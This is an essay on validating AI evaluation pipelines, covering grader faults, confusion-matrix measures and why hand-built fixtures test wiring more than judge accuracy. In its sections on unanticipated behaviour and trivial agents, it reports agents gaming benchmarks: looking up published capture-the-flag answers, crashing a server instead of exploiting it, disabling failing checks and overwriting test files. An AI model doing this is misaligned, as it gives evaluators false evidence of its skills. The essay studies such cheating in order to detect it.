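# Hand-built test cases and independently labelled runs in the validation of AI evaluation pipelines

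## What an evaluation pipeline does and where it can go wrong

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving a task to a language model, or to an agent (a model that works in a loop and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line), recording what happens, and grading it. One attempt at one task is a run, and the written record of the run is its transcript. An evaluation can involve thousands of runs, so people rarely grade them all by hand. Instead, they write software that assigns each recorded run a verdict and turns the verdicts into a number, such as a success rate. The whole process, from recorded run to reported number, is an evaluation pipeline.

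The grader is whatever assigns the verdict. It can be a script, a person or another language model, and a language model that grades is called a judge. Publishers use different terms. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", and *Scanners*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software documentation, calls a grader a "scorer".

A pipeline can report a wrong number for two different reasons. In a connection fault, something that one stage produces never reaches the next stage or ends up in the wrong place. In the extreme case, no later stage reads the verdict at all. In a judgement fault, every stage passes on its result correctly, but the result itself is wrong. One obvious test case can expose a connection fault, but it takes many runs with known right answers to learn how often a grader errs.

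### From the task to the reported figure

The chain can fail at the text of the task, before any agent has acted. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, describes a connection fault at this point. The data for BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, stored the answer options in a different field from the question. The main pipeline copied the options into the prompt, but the loader for a second group of frameworks did not, so models were asked to choose among options they could not see. The researchers caught the fault only by reading the exact text sent to the models and comparing how many usable answers remained for each setup. A task can also reach the model in full but contain a mistake. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an independent evaluator, that told agents to reach a stated score when the grading required them to exceed it.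 Models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it.

The transcript comes next, and it can include actions the agent never took. TAU-bench Airline is a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer, and its grader compares the final booking database with the one the correct actions would have produced. To produce that reference database, the grader replays the correct actions through the agent's environment, which adds them to the same list as the agent's own actions. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found the grader's actions mixed in with the agent's in 68% of 2,334 public records on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the full correct sequence appeared anyway. The judgement fault at this stage is to mistake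 the transcript for the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, so a grader that reads only the closing message will pass an agent that booked nothing.

HAL also had a grader that often did not run. The leaderboard tests the same models in different scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. On the 41 TAU-bench airline tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose scaffold trailed one built for the benchmark by 13 points. TAU-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends, and the general-purpose scaffold often sent a last message and stopped without triggering that ending. The grader therefore ran on 51% of its episodes, compared with 98% for the other scaffold, and the pipeline recorded the ungraded episodes as failures. When Liu graded those episodes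 under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two scaffolds tied.

A grader's rule can still be wrong after the grader is reconnected. Most of that gain came from tasks where the agent only has to look things up, and on those tasks the rule passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the gain was smaller, from 0.28 to 0.33, but more convincing, because the agent itself had made the required change in each of the 23 episodes that newly passed.

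Coding benchmarks have the same problem. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), nearly a third of the disagreements between graders came from pipeline failures unrelated to the quality of the solution. In about 178 cases, a missing or corrupted file made every later command fail, so the pipeline never tested the agent's code.

Errors in the grader's own judgement often come from excessive strictness. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". An Anthropic researcher also found ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much each problem contributed to the 53-point difference, so the share due to rigid grading is unknown. The answer key can also be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in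 AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists mathematics questions whose official solutions treat exponential depreciation as linear.

The pipeline then parses the grader's output, and in many tests the model's answer too, into a value that a program can count. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), one text-matching rule could parse only 44% of a model's answers to the question set TruthfulQA, and the other 56% defaulted to "incorrect". Parsing can also extract the wrong value. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that correctly computed 0.61, but the pipeline picked up the number 2 from the agent's code, where it set rounding to two decimal places, and marked the answer wrong. The same computation passed when the output was tidier.

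That second kind of parsing error could be classed as either fault. I would count it as a judgement fault, because a value still gets through and a check that looks only for a value would miss the error.

 

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends forcing a judge to answer in a fixed, machine-readable format, which removes much of the guesswork.

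Aggregation turns many values into one. HAL's cost column was wrong because the software summed two nested log entries for the same model call. This exactly doubled the token count in 70 of 134 runs, while 46 were correct. One row listed $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99. The judgement fault at this stage is choosing a summary that doesn't measure what the reader needs to know. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the first measure where one success is enough and the second where users need consistency. Reporting 98% for a customer-service agent would therefore mislead the customer, even though the arithmetic is correct.

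The last stage is the published figure. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but the archived numbers were still unchanged as of early November 2026. A published comparison can also mislead when it mixes scores graded under different criteria, even if each score is correct under its own criteria, because the differences reflect the grading as well as the agents. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, revised its criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed and two models swapped places.

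None of the errors that Liu found on the two leaderboards triggered a warning. In the worst of them, a re-grading command failed to recognise the type of four files, rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools, and printed scores 59 to 82 points too low. Liu expects similar faults elsewhere because other pipelines have the same kinds of parts. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't based on a survey of those pipelines. The proposed remedy for the ungraded episodes is to publish the share of runs that reached the grader, which takes little effort. Most readers would have noticed a problem if the result had been reported as "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".

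### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Once the connections work, the remaining question is how often the grader errs. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 runs, and a judge must flag those in which the agent cheated, for instance by deleting a failing test. A positive is a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose also that careful reviewers have correctly determined whether the agent cheated in each run. The counts below are invented.

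| | Agent cheated | Agent did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the run | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Judge did not flag it | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The two errors are the 2 misses and the 19 false alarms. Four common measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity, which many AI papers call recall, is the share of true positives that the judge flags: 8/10, or 80%.
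- Specificity is the share of true negatives that it leaves unflagged: 171/190, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8/27, or about 30%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (8 + 171)/200, or 89.5%.

Accuracy can rank a broken pipeline above a working one. The working pipeline's accuracy is 89.5%, but a judge that never flags anything would be right about all 190 honest runs and wrong about the 10 cheating runs, for an accuracy of 95%. A pipeline with a connection fault that discards every verdict and records "no cheating" by default would also score 95%, although its sensitivity is zero.

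The reason is prevalence, the share of runs that are truly positive, which here is 5%. Accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With these counts, accuracy is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.895. Specificity has nineteen times the weight of sensitivity, so a judge can miss nearly all the cheating and lose little accuracy.

Precision also depends on prevalence. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reviews 200 runs of which 100 involve cheating, it flags 80 cheating runs and 10 honest ones, and its precision is 89% instead of 30%. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of each kind is therefore a poor guide to precision on runs where cheating is rare.

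The errors also distort the reported cheating rate. The judge flagged 27 of 200 runs, so the pipeline would report cheating in 13.5% of them, when the true figure is 5%. Correcting the rate requires estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are also uncertain.

Reviewers who check only the flagged runs fill in only the top row of the table, so they learn the precision but nothing about the misses. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise sampling unflagged runs too. The gap is easy to overlook with a scanner, which is a tool that searches transcripts for problems. UK AISI explains that scanners often return a result only where they detect something. A missing result may therefore mean that the transcript is clean, that the scanner missed a problem, or that it never ran.

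Many capability benchmarks treat success as the positive class. In these benchmarks, a miss is a solved task that the pipeline records as a failure, as in Liu's 23 airline episodes, and a false alarm is an unsolved task that it records as a success.

### Test cases, real runs and the word "validation"

The table needs runs and true labels, and both can come from the pipeline's builders or from elsewhere. A fixture is a test case that the builders wrote, with the expected verdict fixed in advance. A wiring test sends an input through every stage and checks that the resulting verdict reaches the final report. An external run comes from a real system, and the builders neither wrote nor staged it. An independent label is a verdict on a run, given by someone who did not build the pipeline and has not seen its output.

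In *Scientific Agents* (2026), researchers wrote grading rules for a set of biology problems and tested them on synthetic fixtures. The tests exposed two bugs, including a rule that expected a name in a different format from the one the preceding step produced. The standard rules also rejected only 16 of 32 adversarial cases. Yet when the researchers applied stricter rules to the real model responses, no score changed. The fixtures revealed defects but did not measure how often those defects affected real runs. The paper states that its test counts describe synthetic fixtures, not benchmark problems.

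Engineers have long made a similar distinction between verification, which checks that a system was built as specified, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *verification* (2024) as confirmation, through objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". In its entry for *validation* (2024), the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". IEEE's *System Validation* points out that a system can pass every verification check and still fail validation because the requirements were wrong.

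An evaluation pipeline's specification might require it to send each transcript to the judge, record the judge's answer, and report the share of runs flagged. A wiring test helps to verify that the pipeline does this. Validation means measuring how often the verdicts are right on the kind of runs that people will use the pipeline to grade. This is narrower than the standard definition, which allows validation under simulated conditions. The standard definition therefore does not rule out constructed cases, but anyone who relies on them has to show that they resemble the intended use.

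Both Electropedia entries adapt the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced that edition. The terms have never had agreed definitions in AI. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, notes that people use some key terms inconsistently even within the field. With *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

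Many authors use "validation" both for checking a pipeline's scores and for checking its configuration, sometimes in the same document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. A few pages later, it recommends "larger validation runs" to make sure that an evaluation is configured correctly. A team that did only the larger runs could truthfully report that it had validated its pipeline, even though it had never compared the scores with human judgements.

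## Why passing obvious cases shows only that the pipeline is connected

Programmers use the word "validation" as loosely as the official guidance does. One public Python script, *Source code for olmo_tap.final_evals.elo.scripts.validate_judge*, is described as "End-to-end validation of the judge pipeline against a hand-crafted pair". It belongs to a project that ranks medical question-answering systems in a tournament in which a judge picks the better of two answers.

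Both answers in the pair respond to a question about treating an underactive thyroid. One recommends levothyroxine, the standard drug, and gives doses and a schedule for blood tests. The other recommends banana smoothies and sunlight, and says the thyroid is in the abdomen. The script shows the pair to the judge in both orders under three rubrics (written grading instructions) for factuality, calibration and clinical utility. The check passes if the sensible answer wins under all three. Running it costs about one cent.

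This check is useful because it can pass only if the pipeline finds the rubric files, reaches the judge, parses the replies and credits the win to the right answer. But the tournament needs a judge that can choose between two plausible answers, and the script doesn't test whether it can. The script also tests a different judge from the one that will decide the ranking, because it can't be run with Anthropic's Opus models, which the project reserves for the headline results, and uses the cheaper Sonnet instead.

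### A result that a poor judge would also produce

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. The thyroid pair meets the first condition for the claim "this judge is accurate" but fails the second, because almost any working language model would prefer levothyroxine to smoothies. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's standard to prediction software, using a test that a model with the flaw in question will probably fail.

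An example with invented numbers shows how much the second condition matters. The judge must again flag runs in which a coding agent cheated, and it is either good or poor. A good judge catches 95% of real cheating and 99.9% of obvious cheating, such as a run in which the agent announces that it is deleting a failing test. A poor judge catches 40% of real cheating and 99% of obvious cheating.

The builders write ten obvious positive fixtures, and the judge flags all ten. The probability of this result is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990, for the good judge and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, for the poor one. The ratio of these, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.1, and it is the factor by which the result should multiply the odds that the judge is the good one. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the judge is good at 52%.

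Now suppose the judge evaluates ten real runs that independent reviewers have labelled as cheating, and flags nine. The probability of flagging exactly nine is 0.315 for the good judge (10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05) and 0.0016 for the poor judge (10 × 0.40⁹ × 0.60).

| Result | Probability if the judge is good | Probability if the judge is poor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10 of 10 obvious fixtures | 0.990 | 0.904 | about 1.1 to 1 |
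| Flags 9 of 10 labelled real positives | 0.315 | 0.0016 | about 200 to 1 |

The judge scored lower on the real runs, yet that result is far better evidence that it is good. Even odds become 99.5%.

More fixtures of the same kind would barely help. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so the judge would need about 585 passes in a row to match the evidence from the ten real runs. Even that figure assumes the fixtures are independent tests, which 585 variations on one obvious idea would not be. A failure is more informative. If the judge missed one of the ten obvious fixtures, the odds would shift by a factor of about 9 towards the poor judge, although the builders should first check for a broken connection.

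Passing the same ten fixtures is strong evidence that the pipeline is connected. A pipeline that loses every verdict and records "no cheating" by default would fail all ten. One that recorded verdicts at random would pass all ten about once in a thousand tries, whereas a connected pipeline with even the poor judge would do so nine times in ten. However, a broken pipeline that flags everything by default would also pass ten positive fixtures, so the builders need some obvious negatives to rule that out.

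The ratio of 200 to 1 compares only two kinds of judge, and Mayo warns that the better supported of two hypotheses can still be poorly tested if they don't cover all the possibilities. Her example is a single white swan, which refutes "all swans are black" but does little to establish that 90% of swans are white. A judge that catches 70% of real cheating would flag at least nine of the ten runs about 15% of the time, and a judge that catches 90% would do so about 74% of the time. The ten runs are therefore good evidence that the judge catches more than 40%, weaker evidence that it catches more than 70%, and almost no evidence that it catches more than 90%.

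In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes a similar argument about red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur judges an evaluation on the largest factor by which one result can shift belief for a given testing budget. By this measure, the eight evaluation suites Kaur audited are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

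Real cases can also make a weak test if nearly all of them have the same right answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a pipeline with a language-model judge to decide whether citations written by AI models were real. The researchers had committed in advance to using the judge at scale only if it reached 90% agreement with blind hand-checked labels, and the pipeline reached 96%. But only six of the citations in that check were fabrications. Because the rest were real, a judge that answered "real" every time would have scored 88%, two points below the threshold and with four fewer correct answers than the pipeline.

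The researchers recognised the problem and reported a second, stratified check, in which the pipeline's weighted accuracy was 72%, against 55% for always answering "real". Only the pipeline was right on 57 citations, and only the constant answer was right on 21. The score was much lower than 96%, but this time it distinguished a working judge from a useless one. The check also found a weakness outside the judge, which never examined citations that an earlier stage had accepted as real. Only 12 of 20 such verdicts were right.

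### Tidy cases

The fixtures in the worked example were weak evidence because they were too easy. Constructed cases tend to be easier than real ones, even when nobody means to make them obvious, because the writer usually puts in one clear fault and leaves everything else in order. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written clinical notes, planted exactly one error in each test pair, whereas real notes often contain several. The same judge scored 0.939 on the constructed errors and 0.827 on errors that physicians had curated.

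A constructed fault can look realistic and still be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to imitate beginners' faulty programs, with one logical error in each. Annotators who did not know the source rated the imitations as more plausible than real student work, by 4.27 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. Yet 28.3% of the real errors fell into the category "Other", which included programs with several faults and programs built on the wrong approach. An expert who inspected the synthetic programs one by one might approve nearly all of them without noticing how much of the range of real student errors was missing.

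Constructed cases may also be easier for judges because they are more familiar. Many tests of judges use text written by other language models, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that the style of such text and many of its failures are comparatively familiar to contemporary judges. The paper reports a substantial gap between judges' performance on that text and on real students' mathematical reasoning.

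### One person's idea of the property

If the same person wrote the fixtures and the judge's instructions, both come from that person's idea of what counts as cheating, or as a good answer. A mistake in that idea will appear in both, so the test will pass despite the mistake.

Suppose a builder thinks of cheating as tampering with tests. The builder writes a judge prompt about tampering, positive fixtures that show tampering, and negative fixtures that show honest work. The judge labels every fixture correctly. It then labels a real run as honest even though the agent copied the answer from a later version of the code, because neither the prompt nor the fixtures treated copying as cheating. A hundred more fixtures from the same builder would probably leave out copying too.

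People also change their idea of the property once they see real output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) called this "criteria drift" and reported that developers kept revising their criteria as they graded model outputs. A fixture written before any real run therefore reflects its author's first idea of the property, which is the one most likely to change. *LLJ Cards* (2026) asks people who use language models as judges to document what they are trying to measure and how they validated any new criteria they propose.

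*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the general principle that the evidence used to build a claim should not also be used to test it. Developers break this rule whenever they adjust a judge until it passes their hand-built test cases and then cite the passes as proof of accuracy.

### Behaviour that nobody imagined

Hand-built test cases can cover only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and agents regularly do things that nobody anticipated. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found examples in the records of its past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman summarise the findings in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

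One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. The agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called the flag, and the grader passes any run that submits it. A builder testing this grader would naturally write one test case with the right flag and one with a wrong flag, and the grader would handle both correctly.

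But the competitions were over, and former contestants had published their solutions. CAISI found three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 passed by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and one in which the older o3 did the same. In one of the GPT-5 runs, the model downloaded a write-up, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found. The flag was correct, but the run gave no evidence of the hacking skill that Cybench is supposed to measure.

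*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's prompts did not forbid agents from looking up flags or walkthroughs. The agents therefore arguably broke no rule, but this doesn't matter for grading, because the score was supposed to reflect skill and in these runs it didn't. The missing rule also suggests why a fixture for this case was unlikely, since the evaluators had not yet put the distinction into words.

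Other benchmarks had similar gaps. On CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability, and the grader checks the target server for an effect such as a crash. GPT-4o sent one server a stream of random data until the server stopped responding, which passed the check without exploiting the vulnerability. Tricks like this produced successes in 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of the benchmark, compared with 0.3% for the Cybench lookups. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of repairing the code that made it fail.

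These percentages are lower bounds. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three language models reviewed each transcript, given the intended solution and an "other" category for cheating that the rubric did not list. People then confirmed the successful cases, but the reviewers may have missed some. In a later audit, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), which they put at about four times the earlier estimates. This figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, which is a share of all logs. At either rate, cheating is too rare to find reliably by reading a handful of transcripts, and a fixture can't reveal it until somebody knows to write one.

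Unexpected behaviour can also make a grader reject good work, as happened on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. The benchmark team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives a breakdown that Anthropic left out. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 to a different scaffold raised its score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading added another 17 points. The team marked eight tasks correct after reading the model's answers and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. The new verdicts are not independent labels, because the team built the benchmark.

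The numerical faults came from the way the grader allowed for rounding and random variation. The team had run every task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further result should usually fall. The grader accepted answers inside the interval. This worked when the three results differed slightly. But some tasks gave exactly the same number each time, so the interval had zero width, and the grader rejected correct answers over tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic.

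The team could not have found this fault by feeding its own results back through the grader, because it had used those results to set the intervals. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known working output that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders are correctly configured. This is good advice, but a reference solution taken from the team's own runs would have passed here too.

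The grader also rejected answers from agents that had used a valid method the team did not expect. Such cases were hard to foresee when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. Stronger agents reached parts of the tasks that weaker ones had never reached, and they found more valid methods. CAISI (2025) raises a similar concern that more capable models may also become better at finding new ways to cheat. Fixtures that seemed complete for one generation of models may therefore miss cases that arise with the next.

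### Accidental clues

A fixture can also differ from its counterpart in ways the author did not intend. In the thyroid pair, the good answer is about 95 words long and contains doses and drug names, while the bad one is about 54 words long and contains almost no technical detail. A judge that always chose the longer answer, or always chose the one containing the word "levothyroxine", would pass the script under all three rubrics and in both orders.

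The pair also cannot show that the judge receives the right rubric for each criterion. The same answer should win on factuality, calibration and clinical utility, so the script would pass even if the pipeline sent the judge the factuality rubric all three times.

Clues of this kind can go undetected even after extensive statistical checks. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a test in which judges chose between a correct answer and a false one written by another model. Judges needed to output only "A" or "B", so the software limited replies to five tokens, or short pieces of text. The same limit was mistakenly applied to one of the models writing false answers in Turkish, which cut its answers to a few words.

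Truncation made one judge, GLM, seem weak in Turkish. It chose the correct answer in 64% of the Turkish pairs, compared with 96% of the English ones. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 pairs to 500, because the larger sample only measured the same artefact more precisely. An experiment with false answers from a different model also seemed to confirm the result, and Ballı worked out a detailed explanation for it. Ballı then read the raw answers, found the truncation and removed the limit that caused it, and the gap disappeared.

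This accident made the judge look worse than it was, whereas the length difference in the thyroid pair could make a judge look better than it is. A person writing fixtures by hand would probably notice an answer that stopped after three words, but might not notice that they write longer, more careful prose for the good examples.

### Would harder fixtures be enough?

A defender of fixtures could accept all this and answer that the builders should write better ones, such as a plausible answer with a slightly wrong dose instead of smoothies.

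There is good evidence that careful fixtures can find serious faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into the runs of clinical agents. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the seeded errors, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The same blind spot affected unmodified runs. Of 587 that the grader had passed, a rule-based checker flagged nine (1.5%) because the agent had rightly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

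The hand-built cases could not show how much it mattered. The 91% is an average that depends on which faults the researchers chose and in what proportions, and a set with more skipped checks would have given a lower figure. The 1.5% had to come from real runs, and even that figure covers only the kinds of fault that the checker's rules describe.

Builders also need to know how difficult a fixture is for a poor judge. In the worked example, the real positives were strong evidence because the poor judge caught only 40% of them. A hard fixture is equally strong evidence only if the poor judge would also miss it about 60% of the time. Builders can guess whether it would, but to check the guess they need to know how judges perform on real runs with known answers, which is the measurement the fixtures were supposed to replace.

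Harder cases do not solve the other problems. *SynthTools* (2025), a system that simulates software tools for training agents, uses a judge that its developers refined on hand-crafted edge cases, including subtle inconsistencies between data fields, until it reliably caught each type of error. They then tested it on 698 cases covering three kinds of failure and three kinds of success that they had defined. The judge was right in 680 (97%), with no false positives. This is convincing evidence that the judge recognises those kinds of failure. We can infer little from it about how the judge would handle cases outside the six kinds, and the test did not measure how often such cases would occur.

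Builders can reduce some of these weaknesses. They can ask other people to write the fixtures, which brings in more than one idea of the property. They can also create each bad case by making a single recorded change to a good one, which leaves less room for accidental clues. Ballı showed that a simple text comparison then catches every case where the change wasn't made. But other people can also write only the cases they can imagine. Before CAISI read its transcripts, a careful outsider might well have written the same two Cybench fixtures, one with the right flag and one with the wrong flag.

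Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to draw the validation set from real logs that the grader has already processed, to cover every category of verdict, and to use labellers who ideally haven't seen the grader's output. When a category is rare or missing, they suggest collecting more data or adding synthetic cases.

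## Writing hand-built cases that do their proper job

A fixture suite can find a broken connection in minutes, before anyone pays for labels, but only if its cases test the places where connections can break. Two runs with obvious verdicts test only a few of those places.

### A basic suite

The builders start from the criteria. Suppose a judge checks coding transcripts for four kinds of misconduct: tampering with tests, copying a published solution, inventing results and ignoring an instruction. The builders write one transcript in which the agent behaves well and four that each contain only one kind of misconduct. They run all five transcripts under all four criteria, which gives twenty verdicts, with one clear positive and four clear negatives for each criterion. If the pipeline sent the judge the same criterion four times, several verdicts would be wrong and would expose the fault, which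 the thyroid pair could not have done.

The other cases test what happens when something is missing, unreadable or too long.

| Case | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positive for one criterion | A flag under that criterion only | No flag: the pipeline loses verdicts, or the judge misses even a plain example. A flag elsewhere: the pipeline mixes up criteria |
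| Clear negative | No flag | The pipeline flags by default, or the parser reacts to a stray word in the judge's reply |
| Empty transcript | "Ungraded", with a reason | Missing runs count as successes or failures |
| Agent that does nothing, on every task | No success on any task that requires action | The success rule already holds before the agent acts |
| Judge reply that the parser cannot read | "Ungraded", with a reason | A default verdict hides failures of the judge |
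| Transcript longer than the judge can take in | The right verdict, or "ungraded" | The software cuts transcripts without warning |
| One verdict reversed in a batch of 20 | The reported rate moves by 5 points | The report does not use the verdict |

The empty transcript is worth including, even if it looks trivial, because published graders have got it wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 records from 15 agent benchmarks. An empty submission had received full marks on one of them, WildClawBench, but scored zero once the researchers required submissions to pass a validity check.

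*DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biobank in which agents look for drug targets, has a subtler version of the problem. Some of its worlds contain no targets, and an agent that correctly names none earns 15 points for restraint. The scorer treats a missing submission as an empty one, so an agent that runs out of turns can earn the same 15 points, even though agents were told that running out of turns "scores nothing". In six of the eight episodes that earned the points, the agent had made no submission.

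The expected answer can be empty too. The *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, records a 6 October fix to two scorers that gave a perfect score whenever text clean-up left the expected answer as an empty string.

Builders can test how a pipeline handles unreadable judge replies without calling a model, by replacing the judge with a few lines of code that return a fixed reply. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* recommends recording such a reply as unscored, with a reason, and leaving it out of the average. The same documentation warns that Inspect by default converts any word it does not recognise, including "pass", to zero. A grader that returned "pass" for every run would therefore report a success rate of 0%, an error that one clearly positive test case would reveal.

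A reply can also be readable but contradict itself. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judge Reliability Harness* that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged agent transcripts, its written reasoning often disagreed with the score in the structured field. They used a different model for that benchmark. A parser that reads only the score field would miss the conflict, so the builders should write one such reply by hand and decide in advance what the pipeline should do with it.

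For the over-long transcript, the builders can make three versions, with the misconduct near the start, in the middle and at the end. If the judge catches it in only some of them, the software is probably cutting the text, or the judge is overlooking part of it. The builders also need to check that the transcript still includes the task description. Until the same October release, Inspect could drop the task from the recorded conversation when a run outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. A grader would then have read the agent's actions without seeing the task it had been given.

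The last row of the table tests the whole pipeline. Twenty clean transcripts should produce a reported misconduct rate of 0%. If the builders replace one with a clear positive, the rate should become 5%. If they instead replace one with a run that has an unreadable verdict, the report should show 19 graded runs out of 20.

It is also worth breaking the pipeline on purpose, for instance by disconnecting the parser, to confirm that the tests fail. Even experienced teams write tests that always pass. In late October 2026, UK AISI rewrote one of Inspect's own tests to make it "able to fail".

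### An agent that does nothing

Builders run the do-nothing agent on every task in a benchmark so they can compare its score with those of real agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in TAU-bench. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

The 38% comes from tasks that are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise the problem and refuse. The grader checks only that the booking database is unchanged, so it gives the same credit to an agent that understood the ticket conditions as to one that crashed on startup. Only 6% of tasks in the benchmark's retail section have this weakness, so the same do-nothing agent would score far lower there.

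Other trivial agents are worth trying. A few TAU-bench tasks pass any answer that contains the right text, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A", and its judge accepts an empty reply to them. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the benchmark's test files.

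A suspiciously high score can be as informative as a suspiciously low one. When Zhu and colleagues ran trial attacks on CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, which requires tricking a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The agents could reach the server themselves because they shared a network with it. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked that access.

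These checks are part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues applied to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, the grading could misjudge whether the agent had completed the task. A different but overlapping group of seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or could not pass despite having it.

### A release gate that never read the scores

The final connection in a pipeline links the verdict to whatever acts on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a system that lacked this connection. They work for Lumivate, whose agent takes food and drink orders by chat, and studied the version that serves a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and answers questions. It should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it.

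A program generated the conversations, called "rounds". For each round, it chose a scenario such as a large group order or a cancellation, a language (English or Mandarin) and a length of five to nine simulated customer messages. A judge then marked the round pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The verdict that could block the software from shipping came from a separate release gate.

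The gate failed none of the 220 rounds, although the judge wrote fault notes on 125 of them. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the gate's code, which failed a round only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a hard-coded rule, and never used the judge's scores or notes. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate had failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. It had passed all 144 of the other rounds on which the judge had written notes.

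One end-to-end fixture would have exposed this. In one of the study's scenarios, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The builders could have written a transcript in which the agent places an order containing dairy without mentioning the allergy, and required the gate to fail it. The gate would have passed that transcript however good the judge was. A test of the judge alone would have missed the fault, because the judge was already writing notes.

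Writing that fixture would also have revealed a gap in the rubric. Of the 125 notes, 114 described problems with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart, and the judge had recorded 113 of those under brand voice because the rubric had no better place for them. Anyone writing the expected verdict for the allergy case would have had to name the criterion it should fail, and would have found that none fitted.

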